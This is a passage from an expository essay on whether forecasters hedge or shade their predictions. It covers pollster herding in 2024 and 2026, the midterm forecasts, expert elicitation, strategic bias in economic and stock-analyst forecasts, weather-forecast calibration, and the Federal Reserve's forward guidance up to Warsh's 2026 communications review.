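Pollsters can end up agreeing with one another without any dishonesty. Talking Points Memo imagines a pollster in 2024 who finds a ten-point lead when other national polls show two to four. She will naturally suspect a bad sample. She may shelve the poll, or notice that it has too few people from some group and give them more weight, which brings the result back into the usual range. If she would not have looked as hard at a three-point lead, she is herding without meaning to. Jezebel's *I Agree with Nate Silver, the Pollsters Are Herding* cites the political scientist Josh Clinton's finding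 that weighting choices alone could move one poll's margin by up to eight points.

Standard weighting can also make polls agree. Many pollsters ask people how they voted last time and adjust the sample to match the actual result. Suppose, for illustration, that half the voters backed each party last time and 95% of each half will do so again. Once a pollster has balanced the two halves, chance affects only how many switchers she finds. With 800 people, the standard deviation of the lead drops from 3.5 points to about 1.5, and about nine polls in ten will fall within 2.5 points of a tie. That is more bunching than Silver found. Real polls gain less from this method, because people misremember their votes and other adjustments add noise, but his figure in the trillions assumes that pollsters don't weight this way at all. In *Herding, or judgment?* (2024), published on election day, Wang called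 the talk of herding "somewhat overblown" and warned that reweighting can look just like it.

One could separate the two explanations by comparing pollsters who fix their weighting method before they see any answers with pollsters who decide afterwards. A count of close results can't separate them, but it does show that polls in 2024 were not independent measurements, whatever the reason, so their agreement was weaker evidence of a close race than it seemed.

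### Were the even odds of 2024 a hedge?

In the summer of 2024, while Biden was still running, FiveThirtyEight's forecast was close to even, and Silver and *The Economist* were more confident that Trump would win. Silver had left FiveThirtyEight by then, and Morris was in charge. Gelman thought its forecast could be seen as the safe strategy of staying near 50/50. He also thought that Morris, as the newer name, had more reason than Silver to keep his forecast wide, since Silver's reputation could survive the occasional mistake. But in July, in *My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024), Gelman traced the difference to an assumption. FiveThirtyEight's model allowed public opinion to swing as far as it had in 1988, when Michael Dukakis lost a large summer lead, while the other two assumed the small swings of recent elections. FiveThirtyEight's assumption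 about voters is debatable, but Morris may well have believed it.

By the end of the campaign Silver too was calling the race a toss-up, with all seven swing states polling within a point or two. He told Interview magazine that he was less stressed than usual because people would be "equally mad at me either way", which suggests that a toss-up is a comfortable forecast to publish.

The polls also supported that forecast. According to *Washington Post* figures in Political Wire's *Are Midterm Polls Underestimating Republicans?* (2026), polls have favoured one party or the other by an average of two points over the past 14 election cycles. If these errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 2.5 points. A candidate who leads by half a point in every state she needs then has about a 58% chance of winning, and one who leads by a full point has about 66%, so the polls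 did not justify a much higher forecast.

When seven states are nearly tied and the polls tend to miss in the same direction everywhere, one candidate will often win them all, so Trump's sweep of the swing states was compatible with even odds, though it made them look evasive. Silver wrote afterwards, in *The model exactly predicted the most likely election map* (2024), that the final swing-state margins were quite close to the polling averages. If pollsters had herded towards a tie, forecasters would have passed on the pollsters' caution without adding any of their own, but the small polling errors in the swing states make herding less likely.

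### The 2026 midterms

Forecasters had a chance to make confident predictions about the congressional elections of November 2026. Democrats won between 255 and 260 seats in the House, where 218 make a majority, and took the Senate by 56 to 44. Morris, who now runs the forecasting site FiftyPlusOne, collected the final odds in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (2026). Stevenson (2026) gives the Senate figures for VoteHub and Decision Desk HQ in *Final Polls Reveal Democrats’ Chances of Flipping the Senate*.

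| Forecaster or betting market | Chance that Democrats win the House | Chance that Democrats win the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin (Silver's current site) | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket (market) | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi (market) | 94% | 75.5% |
| *The Economist* | 92–93% | about 50% |
| VoteHub | 89% | 68% |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 65% |

None of the forecasters put the House near 50-50. Their Senate forecasts varied much more, and *The Economist* gave even odds. Fear of being wrong probably doesn't explain those even odds, because *The Economist*'s model had given Democrats a 19-in-20 chance of winning the House as early as April, according to *Our prediction model for America's midterm elections* (Segger, 2026). FiftyPlusOne's first forecast, in August, gave them only an 85% chance.

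Forecasters had good reason to be unsure about the Senate, where Democrats needed 51 seats. Before the vote, Morris estimated that Democrats would win 54 seats if the polls missed as they had in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, but only 50 if they missed as they had in recent presidential years (quoted in Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts*, 2026). The polls' lean was under one point in those midterms, but they overestimated Democrats by about 3, 4.7 and 2.9 points in 2016, 2020 and 2024. A forecaster who trusted only the midterms would have been confident of a Democratic Senate, while one who gave all five elections equal weight would have made the Republicans slight favourites. Honest forecasters who disagree about which past elections are relevant could therefore give odds as different as 50% and 82%.

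Morris points out that the more confident forecasts scored better, and his own came first on the House and second on the Senate. This was inevitable once the favourites won, because whoever gives the winner the highest probability gets the best Brier score. Every forecaster who favoured the winner also looks underconfident. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 79% should expect a score of about 0.17, but on this one event she scores 0.04. If the Republicans had held the Senate, the coin flip would have ranked first.

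Pollsters did worse than forecasters, though people disagree about how badly they did. Political Wire's *Polling Experts Hail ‘Great Night’* (2026) cites a report in *The Guardian* that the polls predicted much of the Democratic wave, while Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, says they underestimated it. Late House polls put Democrats about 9 points ahead nationally, but Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, expected the final margin to be about 14.

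Many of these polls had been suspiciously alike. Political Wire's *The Polls Have Been Unusually Similar* (2026) reports that just before the election the *Washington Post* found less variation than it would normally expect in 13 of 27 races, including the Senate races in Maine and Texas. After the election, *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five pollsters in six close Senate races, all of which Democrats won. Every miss of more than five points understated the Democrats, and Emerson, which had the largest average error, missed substantially in both Maine and Texas. The most accurate pollster was the *New York Times*/Siena, the one Silver had exempted when he accused everyone else of herding in 2024.

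If pollsters shade their numbers toward the consensus, then when a poll stands out from the average, the result should on average be even further out in the same direction. Morris's final poll had Democrats up 12, above the average of 9, and the result was heading for 14. Herding would produce this pattern, but so would an honest mistake shared by many pollsters. Morris blames most of the miss on likely-voter models, the methods pollsters use to guess which respondents will vote. Nuttycombe and Foley, in *Total Recall Bias*, found another shared error. Some people who voted for Trump in 2024 no longer say so, so pollsters who weight by recalled vote count too many Trump voters. They estimate that this took one or two points from Democrats in a typical national poll. Pollsters who use this correction will make the same error even if they never look at each other's numbers.

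### How long would it take to know?

The small number of elections has limited every check so far. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) compares a pundit who flips a coin with a forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time, which was FiveThirtyEight's record over four presidential elections. After one election, the forecaster has only a 37.5% chance of being ahead, because often both are right or both are wrong. It takes 24 elections, or 96 years, for that chance to reach 95%. Separating a perfect forecaster who says 89% from a rival who says 85% takes 2,588 years.

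Each election has results from 50 states and the District of Columbia, but they provide less evidence of a forecaster's accuracy than 51 independent results would, because a forecaster who is wrong about Wisconsin is probably wrong about Michigan too. Under a formula that Grimmer and colleagues give, if the correlation between any two states were 0.5 (an invented figure), the 51 results would provide about as much information about her accuracy as two independent ones.

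In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), Gelman argued that Grimmer and colleagues had overstated their case by judging forecasts only by whether they picked the winner. Forecasters also predict the margin, so a model that predicted easy Republican wins in 1984 and 1988 gives more evidence of skill than two correct guesses of the winner would. Grimmer and colleagues answered that it would take 48 years to show that even a forecaster who is right 85% of the time does better than a coin flip. Gelman held to his point about margins, and Morris, who joined the exchange, also wanted to grade forecasts by their distance from the actual vote share. Gelman did concede that data can rule out the worst forecasts, such as those that gave Clinton a 99% chance of winning, but cannot rank the reasonable ones.

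Hedged and unhedged forecasts can both be reasonable, which makes hedging hard to detect. Grimmer and colleagues even suspect the opposite fault, arguing that true uncertainty is much wider than forecasters report because their models leave out several sources of error, such as changes in who answers polls. Suppose a forecaster gives favourites 80% when they deserve 88%, the gap in FiveThirtyEight's chart. A test at the usual 5% level would need about 135 independent elections to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. Comparing her forecast vote margins with the results is much more informative, but the same test would still need about 22 presidential elections, or 88 years, to tell a true error of 2 points from a stated error of 3.

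## Do experts hold back when they are asked for numbers?

Presidential elections are too rare to show whether a forecaster hedges. Economists forecast growth and inflation every quarter, some under their own names and some anonymously, so researchers can test whether being named changes the forecasts. Researchers can also question experts in private and include questions whose answers they already know.

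### How an elicitation works

In an expert elicitation, the organisers choose the experts, agree with them what each question means, and usually interview each expert separately. Each question must have a definite answer, such as the number of people a disease will have killed by 31 December. An expert typically gives a low figure, with a 5% chance that the truth is lower, a high figure, with a 5% chance that the truth is higher, and a middle figure. Organisers often ask for the low and high figures first, because people who start with their best guess tend to set the other two too close to it.

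The experts will disagree, so the organisers have to decide whose answers to trust. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing them with extra questions from the same field, whose true answers the organisers know or soon will. If there are 20 of these questions and an expert's ranges are right, about one true value should fall below her low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. Her calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least as far from that pattern by luck as she did. An expert with five true values in each band has ranges that are much too narrow, and scores about 0.0001. An expert whose ranges contain all 20 values, split evenly around her middle figures, scores 0.24.

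Cooke's other score measures information, and is higher when the ranges are narrow. An expert's weight is the two scores multiplied together, or zero if her calibration is below a cut-off. In the long run she earns the most weight by stating what she believes, so the method should remove the incentive to hedge. With only 20 questions, though, even a perfectly calibrated expert's ranges will contain all 20 true values 12% of the time, so the calibration score is a poor test for ranges that are somewhat too wide. Those ranges lower her information score only modestly, while ranges that are too narrow can cut her calibration score a thousandfold. An expert who is unsure how good she is would do better to make her ranges too wide than too narrow.

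Most people give ranges that are too narrow. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, note that ranges meant to contain the truth 90% of the time may contain it as little as 50% of the time. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* describes an informal survey in which experts gave ranges for four quantities, each meant to have a 75% chance of containing the outcome. Fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the ranges, mostly because the pandemic was worse than the experts expected. Laypeople's ranges contained the outcome even less often.

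Averaging experts' forecasts helps, because narrow ranges in different places combine into a wider one. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, the experts' average forecast ranked in the better half of the panel on 36 of 44 questions.

If experts' private ranges are too narrow to begin with, an expert who hedges by giving a wider range in public, because she fears embarrassment, may accidentally give a more accurate one.

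### Economists with and without their names

The Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. *Surveys of Professionals* puts the average panel at around 40 forecasters. The bank publishes each forecast under a code number instead of the forecaster's name. Croushore, the economist who suggested that some forecasters move toward the consensus to avoid bad publicity, explained in 1993 that anonymity lets them take extreme positions they believe in. He also acknowledged a worry that forecasters may take less care when nobody can hold them to account.

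Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in this anonymous survey were more spread out than those in a survey that printed forecasters' names. We would expect this if signing a forecast makes people timid. But the two surveys did not have the same forecasters, and the researchers suspected that the anonymous ones were exaggerating.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that respondents to anonymous surveys may not make new forecasts for them. When the European Central Bank asked the panel of its anonymous survey about this, more than 90% in 2008 and more than 80% in 2013 said that they sent in the latest forecast they already had, according to *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023). If an economist has already adjusted that forecast to suit her clients, submitting it anonymously does not reveal her honest view. Anonymous surveys of AI researchers could have the same problem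 if respondents repeat numbers they have already given in public.

Gemmi and Valchev looked for strategic behaviour inside the Philadelphia survey instead. Each economist has some information that her rivals share, such as their average forecast last quarter, and some that only she has, such as the output of her own model. She will give the shared information too much weight if she wants to blend in and too little if she wants to stand out. For growth three quarters ahead, an economist who raised her forecast by one point ended up about 0.34 points too high on average. One who had been a point below the previous quarter's consensus ended up about 0.57 points too low, after allowing for her revision. She had given her own information too much weight and the shared information too little, as she would if she wanted to stand out. The results for inflation were similar but stronger.

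Gemmi and Valchev concluded that forecasters exaggerate to stand out, as in a contest with one prize. They estimated that the economists' real beliefs differed from one another by 20 to 80% less than their published forecasts. They ran the same test on the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for internal use and publish only five years later, and found neither bias for most quantities. This supports their account, but the staff produce one forecast together, and their discussion may cancel out individual excesses that aren't caused by rivalry.

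The main alternative explanation is that the economists believe what they say. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, attribute the same patterns to forecasters overrating information that only they have. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (mis-)behavior*, found that excessive revisions fit both explanations. Neither explanation involves forecasters holding bolder views than they publish.

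### Who can afford to be bold?

Stock analysts, who forecast company earnings under their own names, show the same tendency. *Who Herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) compared forecasts above the consensus with forecasts below it. If analysts reported their true estimates, both kinds of forecast would be too high as often as too low. Instead, forecasts above the consensus tended to be too high and those below it too low, a pattern economists call anti-herding.

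Marinovic and colleagues got a similar result from 1,318 signed forecasts of American growth published between 1972 and 2004. The forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 that their accuracy justified. The calculation assumes that all forecasters start from the same public view. If they don't, some of the apparent exaggeration is honest disagreement. The researchers also could not rule out that the forecasters were simply overconfident.

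Career stage affects how bold forecasters are. Lamont (2002) found that older, better-established economists made more extreme forecasts, and that these were less accurate. This looks more like exaggeration by established economists than suppression by young ones, because if the young were hiding good information, their elders' bolder forecasts should have been more accurate. The evidence of suppression is better for stock analysts. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, even when accuracy was the same, and that they stayed closer to the consensus. Clement and Tse (2005) found that bold forecasts were more accurate than those that followed the herd. Together, these findings suggest that a junior analyst who copies her colleagues is probably withholding useful information.

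A forecaster's employer can also affect how bold their forecasts are. Mitchell and Pearce's *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* studied economists whom the *Wall Street Journal* surveys by name, and found signs that independent forecasters made more radical predictions than those who worked for financial institutions. Independent forecasters have more to gain from publicity. Ashiya's *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters* (2007) also found that 26 years of growth forecasts were consistent with forecasters seeking publicity.

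Thomson Reuters created an accidental experiment when it made some analysts' research anonymous. Lin's *Anonymous Forecasts* compared these analysts with others who still signed their work. The anonymous analysts became less optimistic and more accurate, especially if they were hard to identify by other means. Signing their work had made their forecasts too optimistic, because analysts need access to company managers, who dislike gloomy forecasts.

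### Forecasting to influence a vote

Forecasters sometimes want their forecasts to change what people do. *Biased Forecasts and Voting* (Bizzotto, Cipullo and Reslow, 2024) models a forecaster who has a stake in a referendum. She can exaggerate to sway voters, but people will trust her less if her forecast proves wrong.

If she lies, she does best to lie about the option that is likely to lose, because if it does lose, nobody will find out how it would have affected the economy. She also has more room to lie about the option whose effects are harder to predict. In one numerical example, a lie changes the chance of winning by only five percentage points, so she stays honest until her stake is worth 1.9 times a perfect reputation. Above that, she exaggerates only about the likely loser, until her stake is worth more than 15 times her reputation and she lies about both options.

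Britain's 2016 vote on leaving the European Union provided a test. Leave was less likely to win and was the more uncertain option, and banks stood to lose from it. On average, financial institutions overestimated the short-term damage to growth by 0.73 percentage points more than other forecasters did. For institutions that newspapers often quoted, the overestimate was a further 0.4 points higher. Financial institutions' forecasts for Remain did not differ from anyone else's, and the gap on Leave had almost disappeared by the end of the year.

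The weak point is that few individual forecasts for Leave exist from before the vote, so the researchers used those published in the following days. This is reasonable because the averages before and after were identical. Banks might also have been sincerely more pessimistic about a shock to their own industry, though that would not easily explain why the most quoted banks were the most pessimistic, and the researchers found no similar gap at the start of the 2008 financial crisis. In this case concern for reputation limited exaggeration, but it did so least where nobody expected to see the outcome, which is also the situation with extinction estimates.

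### Ranges that are both too wide and too narrow

Economists in the Philadelphia survey also report how sure they are by dividing 100% among ranges of growth or inflation. In May 2024, for example, they gave on average a 40% chance that one measure of inflation for the year would be between 2.5% and 2.9%.

Clements (2014), *Forecast uncertainty—ex Ante and ex Post*, compared the uncertainty in these answers with the economists' actual errors. The economists were overconfident about years that ended a year or more ahead and underconfident about years that ended sooner. The working paper, Clements (2012), *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty*, covers surveys from 1981 to 2010. In the last quarter of the year, the economists' implied uncertainty about that year's inflation was about two and a half times what their errors justified. When Clements centred their 50% ranges on their best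 guesses, the ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time.

Clements's explanation rests on how annual growth is calculated. It compares the average level of output in one year with the average in the year before, so a strong first quarter lifts the whole year, while a strong last quarter affects only the last three months. If quarterly growth rates are independent, uncertainty about a year's growth should fall to 83% of its level a year earlier by the first quarter of that year, to 56% by the second quarter and to 15% by the fourth. The economists' stated uncertainty fell much more slowly.

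Fear of embarrassment seems unlikely to explain this pattern. The answers are anonymous, and forecasters who feared being wrong would widen their ranges most for the distant future, where their errors are largest, but the economists' ranges for that period were too narrow. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), by the New York Fed economist Marco Del Negro, found the same reversal in data up to 2022. For forecasts one to two years ahead, typical errors were 1.4 to 2 times as large as the forecasters' answers implied, though these estimates are imprecise, especially for inflation.

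Campbell and Moore (2024), in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, judged the same survey much more harshly. Across the 16,559 forecasts they examined, the economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). When the economists were 100% sure, they were right two-thirds of the time. Optimism does not explain the errors, since Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) reports little evidence of it.

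Mixing near and distant forecasts explains only part of the difference from Clements. If half of the forecasts had been right at least 53% of the time, the overall figure would have been at least 26%.

The studies also measure different things. Suppose an economist gives a 50% chance to growth of 2 to 3%, and a 25% chance each to 1 to 2% and 3 to 4%. Her separate best guess is 1.8%. In years when she answers like this, growth is equally likely to be anywhere between 1.3% and 2.3%. Her best guess is never off by more than half a point, and her probabilities are spread more than twice as widely as her errors justify, so she is underconfident about her best guess. But growth lands between 2% and 3% only 30% of the time, not the 50% she claimed, so she is overconfident about that range.

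Real forecasters do give answers that disagree in this way. *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited* (Clements, 2025) cites earlier evidence that their best guesses are systematically above or below the averages their probabilities imply. In 2012, when Clements centred the short-term ranges for growth on those averages, the ranges were much closer to the right width. He also left out the years before 1981, when some of the inflation answers referred to the wrong year, while the Campbell and Moore data go back to 1968.

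### Overconfidence in private and false precision in public

The best-known evidence against widespread hedging comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the 1980s he began asking experts for probabilities on questions such as whether Quebec would leave Canada. According to Dan Gardner's *Clear, confident and wrong*, there were almost 300 of them, including economists and political scientists. Tetlock promised them anonymity, so they had little reason to protect themselves. Across more than 27,000 of these predictions, the experts were 80% confident on average but right less than 40% of the time, according to a textbook summary quoted by Macmillan Learning. Tetlock usually offered three possible outcomes, so random guesses would have been right a third of the time.

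Experts in Tetlock's study whose forecasts were wrong often said they had been almost right, pointing out, for example, that the Quebec separatists had nearly won their referendum. Outside the study, pundits rarely give numbers, which protects them even more. A commentator who says that a country "could well" break up sounds bold and can later deny having been wrong if it doesn't. Such vague wording can hide a stronger private view, but it can also keep overconfident people from finding out that they are overconfident.

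Officials often express no doubt. The economist Charles Manski calls this "incredible certitude". His main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed American laws will cost. In 2010 it estimated that the health-care bill then before Congress would reduce the deficit by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although the figure depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would react. When Manski suggested publishing ranges, a former director, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, told him that Congress would be highly displeased. The office's economists know that the figure is uncertain, so leaving out the range is strategic reporting, but it makes the forecast sound too certain.

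### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the usual example of well-calibrated experts. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler checked more than 17,000 rain forecasts by National Weather Service staff in Chicago and found that, at almost every level of probability, it rained about as often as the forecasters had predicted. The forecasts in Brier's small sample from 1950 were far less accurate. Weather forecasters learn the outcome within a day and their employer checks their probabilities, while an economist who forecasts annual growth gets only one result a year.

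Regular scoring seems to help with other subjects too. In a three-year tournament, thousands of volunteers answered hundreds of forecasting questions about world events and received scores. Their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points. But organisers also trained some of them and designed the questions carefully, so scoring was not the only difference from Tetlock's earlier experts.

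Commercial weather forecasters have the same information but a different audience. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Silver reported that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Viewers blame the forecaster for a ruined picnic but treat unexpected sunshine as good luck. By the penalty formula used earlier for the football pundit, a forecaster who believes 5% and says 20% is acting as if unexpected rain were almost five times as bad for her as unexpected sunshine. Silver also reported that the channel avoided saying 50% because it sounds indecisive, so it rounded to 40% or 60%.

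## Are central banks vague on purpose?

Weather forecasters can't control the weather, but a central bank sets the interest rate that people want it to forecast. If its officials won't say where the rate will be next year, they may be hiding a plan, or they may not have one yet. Investors care which it is because a central bank's statements about the future affect borrowing costs today.

The bank directly controls only the rate on very short loans. Families and companies borrow for years, and what they pay depends on where lenders expect the short rate to go. Suppose the short rate is 4% and lenders expect it to stay there, so they charge about 4% a year for a two-year loan. If the bank's chair persuades them that the rate will be 3% in the second year, they will accept about 3.5%, although the bank has not changed anything yet. (Lenders also add a premium for risk, which this example leaves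 out.)

### Forecasts and promises

Forward guidance is what a central bank says publicly about the likely future course of its interest rates. *Current Issues in Forward Guidance* (Adrian, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes two kinds. In "Delphic" guidance, named after the Greek oracle, the bank explains what it expects to happen and what it would probably do in response. In "Odyssean" guidance, named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast, the bank promises to act in a certain way even if it later regrets the promise.

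A central bank's forecast can backfire. If the bank says it expects to keep rates near zero for two years, people may spend less because they conclude that it knows the economy is in trouble. Loretta Mester, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, described this problem in October 2019. She expected most people to hear "The economy is slowing", stop listening and "hunker down" (quoted in Gáti and Handlan, 2025, *Reputation for Confidence*).

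An official who refuses to promise that interest rates will stay low may still have a clear forecast and be willing to share it. When rates are already near zero, a central bank can stimulate the economy by promising to keep them low after the recovery has begun, when it would normally raise them. If people believe the promise, long-term rates fall immediately. But when the recovery comes, the bank will want to raise rates, and it must either keep the promise and risk inflation or break it and lose credibility.

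### From obscurity to guidance

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) from 1987 to 2006, joked that anyone who found him unduly clear must have misunderstood him. Until 1994 the Fed did not announce its interest rate decisions, so traders had to work them out from its dealings in the money markets.

The Fed became more open partly because politicians demanded it. Sahm (2026) recalls in *Interrogating confusion at the Fed* that Henry González, a member of Congress, pushed Greenspan relentlessly in 1993 until the Fed agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after five years. Greenspan's successor, Ben Bernanke, wrote in his memoir that an angry reaction to the Fed's 2010 bond purchases made it more important to explain its policies. He held the Fed's first press conference the following April.

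By 2011 the Fed was using its public statements as a policy tool. Interest rates had been near zero since the financial crisis, and that year the Fed announced that they would stay low "at least through mid-2013". Since 2012 it has published the "dot plot" four times a year. Each dot is one unnamed policymaker's view of the right interest rate at the end of a given year.

The most consequential guidance came in September 2020, when the Fed said it would keep rates near zero until the economy had reached full employment and inflation had risen to 2% and was on course to exceed that moderately for some time. Inflation passed 2% the next spring, but the Fed did not raise rates until March 2022, when consumer prices were rising by almost 8% a year.

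It is hard to establish how far the guidance was to blame. Citing Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the IMF, Adrian writes that guidance built around low inflation no longer suited the new conditions. But he adds that forecasters may also have underestimated inflation, and that central banks may have reacted slowly after the outlook changed. A bank that wrongly expected inflation to fade would have waited to raise rates even if it had promised nothing. There is better evidence that the public treats guidance as a promise. The Reserve Bank of Australia reviewed its own guidance, which had named a date, and found that people had understood it as a promise and that the bank's credibility suffered when rates rose.

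Many central banks then stopped giving explicit guidance and began to describe their decisions as "data dependent". Adrian warns that this can be just as opaque if a bank doesn't explain which data matter and how it would respond to them.

### Vagueness as room for surprise

*A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information*, a 1986 paper by the economists Alex Cukierman and Allan Meltzer, explains why a central bank might prefer to be ambiguous. In their model, inflation creates jobs only if it takes people by surprise. The policymaker's concern about jobs changes over time, and the public can only infer it from how fast the money supply has been growing, which also varies by accident. If the policymaker controls the money supply loosely, people take longer to notice that his priorities have changed.

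The central banker cannot fool the public on average, because people allow for his incentives. Unexpectedly high inflation in some years is balanced by unexpectedly low inflation in others. But he can choose when the surprises come. Suppose an extra point of surprise inflation is worth three units to him in a year when he worries about jobs, and one unit in a year when he doesn't. If inflation is a point higher than people expect in the first year and a point lower in the second, he gains two units overall.

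This is strategic hedging, because the policymaker keeps the public uninformed to protect his freedom of action. The account is less convincing for the Fed today. Cukierman and Meltzer's policymaker is vague in how he controls the money supply, while today's central banks announce an inflation target and publish each rate decision the same day. The Fed also has no obvious reason to want higher inflation than people expect, since inflation has been above its target for more than five years.

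### Vagueness as a correction

Laura Gáti of the European Central Bank and Amy Handlan of Brown University offer a different explanation. Crawford and Sobel's engineer had to be vague because he wanted the mayor to spend too much. In Gáti and Handlan's model, the bank and the public want the same thing, but the bank still has to be vague because people misjudge how good its information is.

The model has a shock to the economy that nobody can observe directly, and the bank has an imperfect reading of it. The shock has a variance of 1, and the bank's confidence is

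*H* = 1 / (1 + variance of the error in its reading).

A bank with perfect readings has a confidence, *H*, of 1. If the error in its readings has a variance of 0.25, *H* is 0.8. The bank's best estimate of the shock is its reading multiplied by *H*, because a sensible forecaster discounts an unreliable reading. The public doesn't know *H*, so it forms an opinion of it from the bank's record. Gáti and Handlan call this opinion the bank's reputation for confidence.

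Suppose the bank's reading is 2 and its confidence is 0.8, so its best estimate is 1.6. If it publishes the reading and people think its confidence is 0.9, they will expect 1.8. To make them expect 1.6, it would have to report a reading of about 1.78, which would be a lie, and in the model people who catch the bank lying never believe it again. So the bank gives a range that contains its true reading and sets the width to allow for the public's mistake. Gáti and Handlan prove that, if the bank doesn't want to mislead anyone, it can report an exact reading only when people judge its confidence correctly, or when the reading is zero and there is nothing to correct.

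In *Messaging to a public with its own view on central bank confidence* (2026), Gáti and Handlan solved their model numerically and found that a bank whose reputation exceeded its confidence generally did best with only two possible messages, in effect "higher than normal" and "lower than normal". A bank with too little reputation typically needed four, because people discounted what it said and it had to be more specific to move them. The paper compares such a bank to a doctor with a clear test result and mixed reviews from past patients, who has to choose her words carefully.

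The argument depends on the bank announcing its reading rather than its finished forecast. If it published a forecast of 1.6 and people believed it, they would expect 1.6 whatever they thought of its skill. The Fed publishes its policymakers' forecasts, which weakens this reason for being vague about the economy. But each policymaker makes a separate forecast, and the committee never agrees on a shared one.

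In Gáti and Handlan's model, the central bank does worse when people think it knows more than it does, so it is vague to give them a more accurate impression. Even if the model is right, this isn't strategic hedging, in which an expert worried about her reputation wants people to think she is able.

### What the Fed's drafts show

Gáti and Handlan tested the model on the Fed's internal papers. Since 2005, staff have given the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, several draft statements to choose from at each meeting. There are usually three, though the number ranged from two to nine in the years Gáti and Handlan studied. Draft A suits members who worry most about jobs, draft C suits those who worry most about inflation, and draft B, which the committee almost always chooses, lies between them. The Fed releases the drafts after five years.

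A language model turned each draft into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning, and the distance between the lists measured how much the drafts differed. In December 2008, during the financial crisis, the drafts were very different. One kept the target interest rate at 1%, while another treated naming a target as pointless because the economy was so weak. In April 2014, every draft kept the same rate, and they differed mainly in word order and small qualifications about growth.

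The researchers measured the Fed's confidence by counting words about uncertainty in its meeting transcripts, taking fewer such words to mean more confidence. They measured its reputation with an index of how often newspapers wrote about uncertainty over monetary policy. When the Fed was more confident, its drafts were closer together, as the model predicted. Staff wrote more drafts when the Fed's reputation was lower, also as predicted, but this result did not hold in every test. When the researchers followed the measures over time, a change in reputation had no effect on how precise the drafts were. They concluded that the Fed responds to its reputation less than their model recommends.

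These results suggest that the Fed's wording depends mostly on how sure its officials are, as it would if they were sincere. But the newspaper index is a rough measure of the Fed's reputation, because journalists may write about uncertainty when the economy is hard to predict or when the Fed has been vague, whatever they think of its forecasting. The drafts are also an indirect measure of what the public hears, since the Fed publishes only one of them. A wide range of drafts may reflect disagreement within the committee.

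### The Fed stops giving guidance

Kevin Warsh became chair of the Fed in May 2026. At his first meeting, in June, the committee voted 12 to 0 for an unusually short statement. It left out wording that had suggested the next move would be a rate cut (Rugaber 2026, *Federal Reserve keeps rate unchanged*). Warsh also declined to submit a rate projection, so the Fed's dot plot showed 18 policymakers instead of 19. He announced a task force to review the Fed's communications and said he "wouldn't be surprised" to see a new framework by the end of the year (Saphir 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*).

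Warsh gave his reasons at the press conference (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference*, 2026). He said officials use market prices to learn about the economy, and they learn nothing new if traders are only "reflecting back what we've said". He also said that some committee members thought guidance was wrong for the current moment, while others thought the Fed shouldn't give it at all. According to Saphir, Warsh has long argued that guidance locks policymakers into a path.

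The Fed could act on any of these reasons without claiming to know less than it does, and Warsh held these views before he took the job. But not submitting a dot was also convenient for him. President Trump had chosen him expecting lower rates, while nine of his 18 colleagues expected to raise them by the end of the year, eight expected no change and one expected a cut. If he had submitted a dot, journalists would have tried to work out which one was his, and his forecast might have annoyed either the president or half the committee.

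The June statement was vague about interest rates but definite about inflation. It ended with the unqualified sentence "The Committee will deliver price stability", although the median policymaker expected inflation of 3.6% in 2026 and 2.3% in 2027, above the 2% target.

The Fed's description of its uncertainty barely changed. Its April statement referred to a "high level of uncertainty" about the outlook (TrendMacro, *Data Insights*, 2026). Its June statement referred to "elevated uncertainty", which it attributed partly to the conflict in the Middle East (Federal Reserve, 2026). A year earlier, before Warsh, it had said that uncertainty had "diminished but remains elevated". If the Fed had dropped guidance to sound less sure about the economy, we would expect these words to have become stronger.

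### How markets respond to precision

Lakdawala, Seo and Shim (2026) provide some support for Warsh's argument about market prices in *On the optimal precision of central bank communication*. They studied how the US government bond market reacted to Fed announcements between 1994 and 2025. When the Fed's guidance was more precise, bond prices reacted more strongly to news about the future path of interest rates.

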